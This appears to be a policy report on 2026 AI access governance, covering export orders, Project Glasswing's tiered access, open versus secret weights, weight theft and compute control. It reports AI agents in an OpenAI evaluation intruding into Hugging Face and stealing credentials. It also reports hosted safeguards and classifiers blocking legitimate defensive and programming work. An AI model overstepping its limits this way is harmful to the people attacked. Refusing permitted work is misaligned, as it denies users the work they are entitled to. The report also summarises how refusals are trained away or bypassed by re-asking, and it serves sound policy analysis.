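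Cursor then lost a supplier because it changed owners. SpaceX, which by then also controlled xAI's models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

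OpenAI mentioned safety only in passing, as one of the things a custom contract with a large partner normally covers, and did not say that Cursor's users had done anything dangerous. OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, which the market research firm IDC (2026) expected to benefit. A history of broken contracts is still a legitimate reason to end a contract. Judge Boasberg also ruled in the Facebook case that a company generally has no duty to deal with its competitors, which would make a cut-off like this hard to challenge in an American court.

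Cursor was better placed than Windsurf had been. Its chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. Anthropic promised within hours to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, although Cursor now belonged to a competitor. IDC said Anthropic did this to keep its access to SpaceX's computers. If so, Cursor kept Claude partly because its new owner had computers Anthropic needed, and a small company in the same position would have nothing comparable to offer.

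### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

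The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could use such a method for cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details and that the weakness was narrow. It said other public models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do. It also argued that no developer can currently make a model that nobody can trick, and that requiring this of the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

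Both sides had a point about the danger. Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that weaker models could do the same, and government researchers agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong. But the company was judging its own product, and officials who had just learned of a gap in the safeguards could not know that evening how far it went. The order was still much broader than the danger it described, since German hospitals and all American customers lost the model along with hostile intelligence services.

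The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department had also never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. One of the two legal provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

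On 26 June the department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Every user got this protection at once, but also a classifier that blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

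Anthropic also gave the government more influence over its future models. It promised to let officials test the most advanced ones and their safeguards before release, to set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and to reserve computing power for government research. Early testing may well make releases safer, but the company agreed to it just after the government had shown that it could shut down its best products in an evening. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public under the threat of another shutdown. Bove added that the Defense Department had earlier labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the June order, but a government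 could use the same power to punish a company for such a refusal.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. No order could have recalled either company's model so completely if people had already downloaded the weights. When the department lifted the controls, it left open whether it had the authority to impose them. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

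## AI models reserved for chosen partners

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public but offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to partners it had already vetted (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). This is an example of tiered access, in which a developer gives a stronger or less restricted model only to selected users. Tiered access keeps dangerous abilities away from users the developer hasn't vetted, but it also lets the developer decide which companies get the best tools and which have to wait.

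### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

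Because Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably stop people from using the model for attacks, it gave access only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

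In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in open-source software as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. So nearly four in ten of those checked were false alarms or milder than the model had estimated. The partners' total may be somewhat overstated in the same way, but even a much smaller number would support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands.

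### Who got in and who waited

In April Anthropic described the members only in general terms, and only open-source maintainers had a way to apply. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

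The figure of 100 million described most members and was not a formal threshold, but a measure like this favours suppliers to large markets. An electricity company in a country of six million people could never reach it, even if an attack could black out the whole country. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's tools at the time.

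Some public cyberdefence agencies also waited for access. The US agency, CISA, got full access only in June, two months after the launch, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The EU's agency, ENISA, and NATO were added that month, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few unnamed Indian organisations also joined in June. Japanese banks were on the access list but European banks were not, according to 杨's *特朗普政府持续限制Anthropic最强模型Mythos，海外机构不可访问*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage.

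The US government then began choosing members too. During the June shutdown, ENISA lost its access while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). By 27 June the government had approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations, all American (The News International, 2026, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*). When the controls ended, Anthropic was restoring access for its original American partners but could not give foreign partners a date, according to 杨. European defenders' access therefore depended first on a company's judgment and then on a foreign government's.

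### The head start

The case for reserving Mythos Preview for chosen partners is that defenders who get it first can remove flaws before most attackers are able to find them. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, but the flaw is gone once a defender has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. People outside the programme benefit too. A hospital without access to the model is safer when Microsoft repairs Windows, though this doesn't help if the weakness is in software written only for that hospital.

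This works only if the fixes arrive in time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers don't announce every fix, so the true proportion was probably higher. Still, some maintainers couldn't keep up and had asked Anthropic to slow down. Delay is dangerous because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In one test Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

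The shortage of people to fix flaws is a reason to limit access when volunteers maintain the code, because more people searching for flaws would only have added to the backlog. The argument is weaker for companies that can repair their own software. In three weeks, business customers using Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, fixed more than 2,100 flaws with an ordinary public model. Many of the companies denied access to a stronger model could probably have used it just as productively.

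*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington policy institute, argued that restricting access concentrates control of AI in a few companies and US agencies while diverting money and attention from repairs. It also cited Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, so a freely available equivalent of Mythos would soon exist whatever Anthropic did. It conceded that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of its kind.

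The claim that the restriction diverted effort is the weakest part of the criticism. Stimson pointed to a proposed $700 million cut to CISA's budget, but nothing ties that cut to Anthropic's restriction, and Glasswing paid for some repairs. The criticism about time is stronger, and Anthropic largely agrees with it. Lambert estimated that the head start, which began in April 2026, would end between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, withholding the model would protect people much less, but Anthropic would still have the power to choose who gets it.

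### OpenAI's version

OpenAI criticised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, then on 30 April limited its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026). In August it divided its Daybreak security programme into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that the higher tier got a more advanced model.

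GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, against 166 for an earlier OpenAI model, and that OpenAI raised its rating for cybersecurity danger from High to Critical. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of the harm it could do in the wrong hands. Customers already in the Red tier needed a further approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), though OpenAI said it would extend the model to all of them.

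OpenAI's restriction falls mainly on security work because its security models are separate products. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the best coding results of any model at its launch. From April until Fable 5 appeared in June, companies outside Glasswing therefore lacked the strongest tool for ordinary programming, although the danger Anthropic described was hacking. Anthropic said it could not yet separate the model's programming ability from its hacking ability.

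### When shutting customers out pays

A developer that reserves a model may also compete with the companies it leaves out. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), the economist Gaston Besanson models a developer that sells API access to app makers and also sells its own competing app, to study when it profits from excluding rivals. Such exclusion is foreclosure of the kind Salop and Scheffman analysed, with an AI model as the input that rivals need.

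Besanson measures a reserved model in two ways. The tier gap, $\tau$, is the difference in ability between the reserved model and the public one, divided by the reserved model's ability. If the reserved model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, the gap is 20/80, or 0.25. Exclusivity, $\kappa$, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the reserved model.

The developer's own app uses the reserved model, so a larger quality gap between that model and the ones available to excluded rivals makes the app more attractive than theirs, and some of their users switch. Higher exclusivity shuts out more rivals. The developer gains this advantage only if the reserved model is better and some rivals are denied it. The advantage also lasts longer than one gained by serving rivals slowly, because rivals cannot close it by improving their own software.

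However, Besanson's proof leaves out the lost sales of the stronger model to excluded customers. With hundreds of thousands of them, that loss could exceed the gain. The proof also assumes only one developer, and a second one selling an equally strong model to everybody would end the advantage.

Besanson accounts for lost sales in a related case, where rivals use the same model but get slower or less reliable service. The developer gains by giving them worse service than it gives itself if

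$$\alpha\, m\, s_U\,\big[(1-s_U)+s\big] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the AI service in an app's overall quality, $m$ is the developer's profit margin on its own app, $s_U$ is that app's market share and $s$ is each rival's share. On the right, $p$ is the API price, $\rho$ is the probability that a rival enters the market, $\eta$ measures how strongly entry responds to service quality, and $q$ is the quality rivals get. The left side is the profit from users who move to the developer's app, and the right side is the API income lost when rivals leave or never start.

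Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.75, the margin is 0.5, the developer's share is 0.4 and each rival's is 0.1. The cost parameter, which sets how fast the cost of quality rises, is 1, the entry probability is 0.5 and the entry elasticity is 0.2. For simplicity, market shares stay fixed. The developer improves its own service until further improvement would cost more than it earns. This happens at a quality of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.090, on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality it gives rivals solves $q = 0.1p/q - 0.015$, where the last term is the profit lost when better service makes rivals more attractive.

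At an API price of 0.05, rivals get about 0.064, nearly 30% less than the 0.090 the developer gives itself. At a price of 0.15, the same equation gives rivals 0.115, which is more than the developer gives itself, so the incentive to discriminate disappears. The turning point is a price of about 0.095. A developer that earns a lot from its API has more to lose by driving its customers away. A regulator who forced API prices down without checking quality could therefore make discrimination worse.

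Besanson also applies the model to real companies, but his results don't follow from his inputs. He puts the gap between the service Google gives itself and the service it gives rivals at 0.27, using a weight of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and a cost of 1. With those inputs, the formula for the gap gives at most 0.16, whatever the market shares. Rivals' quality cannot fall below zero, so the gap cannot exceed Google's own quality, which is at most 0.08. His figure of 0.20 for OpenAI is also impossible with the inputs he lists.

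Besanson's exclusivity of 0.95 for Mythos Preview is too low. He based it on about 12 partners, but even 50 partners among the 300,000 business customers he cites would give an exclusivity over 0.999. His figure implies that one customer in twenty had access, when about one in six thousand did. He presents the company figures as illustrations, not estimates, but they contradict his own formulas, so his ranking of companies by risk is not usable. The mechanism he describes doesn't depend on these figures.

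Anthropic showed little sign of shutting out competitors when Glasswing began. It admitted Google and Microsoft, which compete with it directly, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. But these partners gained an advantage over smaller security firms that were not invited.

By August, Anthropic's decisions about access also affected a product of its own, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security's scans now ran on Mythos 5 and that the model was "coming soon" to partners' tools. The safety argument was that customers see only findings and suggested repairs, and cannot ask the model to write an attack. A competitor's scanner built the same way would be equally safe. Anthropic invited other vendors to register, but its own scanner got the model first.

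### Three duties

Besanson would treat a reserved model as a legitimate safety measure if its developer meets three duties. The developer must publish its reason before enforcing the restriction, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for wider release, with periodic reviews. These duties are meant to separate restrictions that prevent harm from those that merely exclude. A restriction that profits the developer can still leave society better off if it prevents enough damage. In April, he judged that Glasswing met all three duties.

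On launch day, Anthropic published its reason for limiting access to chosen partners, and outsiders could check part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

On admission, Besanson's judgment rested on the presence of Google and Microsoft. That is good evidence that Anthropic was not excluding its main competitors, but the duty covers everyone with a comparable need, and Anthropic's own June estimate put those in the hundreds of thousands. It did not come close to meeting this duty until 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened Mythos-class models to applications from security professionals. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers:

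| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing the code for them | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |

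An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply for access to a model that Anthropic offered to about 50 organisations in April. Written criteria and identity checks restrict access less than an invitation list does, and they make an unfair refusal easier to recognise.

The remaining exclusions mostly affect applicants to the top tier and companies that sell to others. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, but told new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them. It reviews every application for that tier with the US government, which gives the government influence over which foreign companies get in. A security firm needs separate approval for each product it builds on the model, and must describe what the product does and who uses it. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it learns about rivals'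 plans through these applications. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. Rejected applicants may reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone else.

Anthropic has only partly met the duty to publish a path to release. It said from the start that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once its safeguards were strong enough, and it then described several stages towards that goal. But it never published a measurable test for "strong enough" or a schedule of reviews. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone, and Axios reported the same day that Anthropic had no clear timeline for giving Mythos 5 to more vetted users. The new safeguards for Fable 5 may have been ready that week, but Amazon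 researchers found a way around some of them within days. Without a published test, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met its own condition or relaxed it.

The duties apply again with every release, because both the gap and the exclusivity change each time. Both can rise again quickly, as they did with GPT-6 Cyber, whose first users were a small group chosen from the defenders OpenAI had already approved for its highest tier.

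## Keeping model weights secret

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview only because nobody outside its control had the model's weights. A developer decides separately whether to publish weights for anyone to download and how much to spend on protecting them from theft. If a company doesn't publish its weights but guards them badly, spies and criminals may get them while its honest customers can't. A company can also publish one model's weights and keep another's secret, as OpenAI and Google do.

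### What a release makes permanent

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the files, share them and run them on machines the developer cannot see. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the abilities the developer permanently loses: detecting misuse, repairing safeguards, choosing users and withdrawing the model. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once, but Z.ai, the Beijing company that published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026, could not have done this for people who had downloaded them.

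Once a model's weights are published, its only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can alter those safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. That training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can undo the refusals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for their own purposes.

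Permanence also benefits users, who keep a working copy even if the developer goes bankrupt or receives an order like the one that shut down Fable 5.

### Marginal risk

A published model may help a criminal who could have got the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies a month with existing tools, and a new open-weight model would raise that to 104. The marginal risk is four break-ins a month, even if the attackers use the new model for all 104. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They reviewed earlier research on misuse and found it insufficient to show how much risk open models add beyond existing technology such as search engines.

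In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or similar weapons. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight model R1. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, Opus 4 scores 143.4 and the updated R1 scores 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error. General ability is a poor guide to ability in biology, but if R1 was nearly as good at biology too, keeping Opus 4's weights secret did little to prevent misuse.

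Marginal risk can mislead when each developer compares its model only with the latest rival. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of break-ins by 4%, each one looks almost harmless, but together they raise the number by 48%. Comparing all ten with the number before the first release would reveal the increase.

### What tests and attacks show

In a worst-case test, developers remove a model's refusals and train it further in a dangerous subject, as a capable attacker would, then measure what it can do. OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace did this before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025. They trained the model on hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, on biology tasks related to creating threats. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High danger level in both subjects. It may have slightly increased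 what people could do in biology compared with other open models. Although OpenAI was testing its own product, the results support the release of gpt-oss, which was weaker than the best closed models of its time. They provide little evidence about stronger models published since.

Governments have tested stronger open models, but less severely. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, though the network had no defenders. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. On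 tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exercises that required it to develop a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full abilities, so both organizations' results probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

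Refusals can be trained away because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so some researchers have tried to keep it out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Filtering made the knowledge substantially harder to restore, whereas earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. It did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated tasks.

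Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data protects people without requiring anyone to control access to the model, so the developer can publish the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. They also had only 6.9 billion weights each, while the largest open models now have around a trillion. Filtering seems less suited to preventing hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it.

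Criminals are already using open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The marginal risk comes from speed, persistence and low cost, which matter to organisations that are slow to install updates. The NCSC's account does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used closed models through resellers, so it is unclear how many attacks secret weights would have prevented.

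### How many months secrecy buys

Withholding a model's weights protects people until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Researchers estimate this period by counting the days since a closed model first matched the best open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

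Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own estimates since early 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking alone.

| Source and date | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
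| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The choice of tests affects the measured lag, partly because developers can prepare models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results show a similar difference. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test and Mythos Preview scored 90%, but on an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 80%. The real lag may therefore be longer than most of the table suggests.

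Raschka also counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that companies may have had equally good models privately before then. For example, Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview two months before Fable 5 came out.

Even the longest of these estimates is less than a year. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's score on the general index that Raschka used. The US government had withheld Fable 5 from foreigners in June. Amazon's Ergo matched that score on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5's release. These results show how soon an open model can match or overtake the general ability of one that a government had treated as a security risk, but they don't show that the open models are as good at hacking.

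The benefit of secrecy therefore depends on what defenders do in the meantime. At the pace of Project Glasswing's first six weeks, open-source maintainers would need more than ten months in total to fix the serious flaws Anthropic had already reported to them, which is longer than any lag in the table. The maintainers may have sped up since, but the model would also have found more flaws.

Security fixes also have to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws they repair. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Anyone can now download a model that does this, so shipping updates sooner would protect people more than keeping another model secret.

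A delay of months may help less against biological threats. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or improving hospitals' defences takes much longer. A six-month delay helps only if a government is already preparing, or if later models improve protection as well as posing the danger.

### Defenders, researchers and countries without a copy

Some defenders against cyberattacks need model weights they can run themselves. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, discovered an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how autonomous AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but their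 safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face therefore used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack after other AI monitoring had detected it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the company's own account doesn't show GLM-5.2 stopping anything, and the company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Vetted access to a hosted model, arranged beforehand, could have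 solved the problem of refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside supplier.

The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had kept its strongest models' weights secret, but this did not prevent the attack because OpenAI itself was running the agents.

Henry Papadatos, who leads the safety group SaferAI, called Delangue's claim overstated. He argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face also has engineers and specialised chips that most hospitals lack, so an open model helps a hospital mainly when a supplier builds it into a product. Cisco, for example, has released Antares, a family of open models that search code for flaws.

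Keeping weights secret also limits safety research, because researchers using an API can see the model's answers but not the internal activity that produced them. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own work on model transparency, requires access to the weights. Open weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse the test or watch it.

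Countries that rely on closed models can suddenly lose access to them, as happened to ENISA and others in June. The Stimson Center argued that the shutdown gave foreign governments a reason to avoid American AI, probably in favour of Chinese models, and that many poorer countries already prefer open models because they can adapt them cheaply to local needs. The French developer Mistral presents its open models as a way to gain national independence.

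Downloading a model makes a country only partly independent, because it still depends on someone else for the next one. Raschka's figures imply that a government that insisted on an open American model would get one about three months behind the best Chinese one. Meta was for years the leading American advocate of open weights, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Companies that had built on Meta's earlier models could keep them but could not download the new one.

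### Who profits from openness and secrecy

Developers that keep their weights secret have a financial interest in believing that secrecy is necessary for safety. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. When anyone can run a model, hosts compete on price and the developer earns less, so secret weights would protect Anthropic's income even if the model were harmless.

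Advocates of openness also have commercial interests. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Amazon rents out computers, so a free model can bring it paying customers. A developer may publish a model to attract users to its other products, or to make a competitor's paid model less valuable. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, so publishing its best models has not deterred investors.

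Some model licences show clear commercial motives. Meta's licence for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected a handful of its largest competitors and almost nobody else. Mistral let anyone download Mistral Large 2 for research but required a paid licence for commercial use, so other companies could not sell access to it without Mistral's agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 was milder, requiring very large commercial users to display the model's name prominently.

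Licences that restrict large commercial users offer little protection from misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights will ignore the terms. A developer therefore cannot plausibly defend these licences on safety grounds, and they give it power over its competitors. They may still be reasonable, because a company that paid to train a model can lose most of its income when a cloud provider with far more customers sells the same model.

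### Guarding weights against theft

A thief who steals a closed model gets it without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, while everyone else still has to go through the API. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out how to prevent this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand:

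1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

Many of the measures RAND recommended are ordinary security practice applied strictly. It advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let few employees reach them, prepare for insiders who turn against the company, and hire outside specialists to try to steal the weights. To defend against the strongest attackers, RAND also recommended completely isolated networks, hardware that stores the weights and releases only the model's outputs, and physical limits on how much data can leave. The researchers thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies. Small developers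 would struggle to pay for these measures, and large ones would depend more on their governments.

None of these measures requires a developer to turn customers away, because a model's answers contain far less data than its weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and a group of servers runs one copy of it. If the servers send out 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes, a limit of twice that rate would not delay customers. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need about 290 days to extract the weights, and the servers' operators would have that long to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

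Some customers can run a model on their own premises without being able to copy it. Google offers Gemini on machines in customers' buildings, including machines with no internet connection, and uses encrypted processing to protect the model. This suits governments and banks that cannot send data outside, though Google cannot monitor use on a disconnected machine as it can on its own servers. The protection also depends on the hardware resisting attackers who physically possess it, which is harder to ensure than the security of a data centre.

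## Monitoring and controlling computing power

Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, and training methods spread almost as easily as weights do. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are housed in data centres, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of companies. Governments have therefore begun to treat compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, as a control point. They can control compute before a model exists, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

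### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for this. The nineteen researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, named four properties that make compute a better control point than data or algorithms:

- Compute is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of power.
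- Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- Few companies supply the chips.

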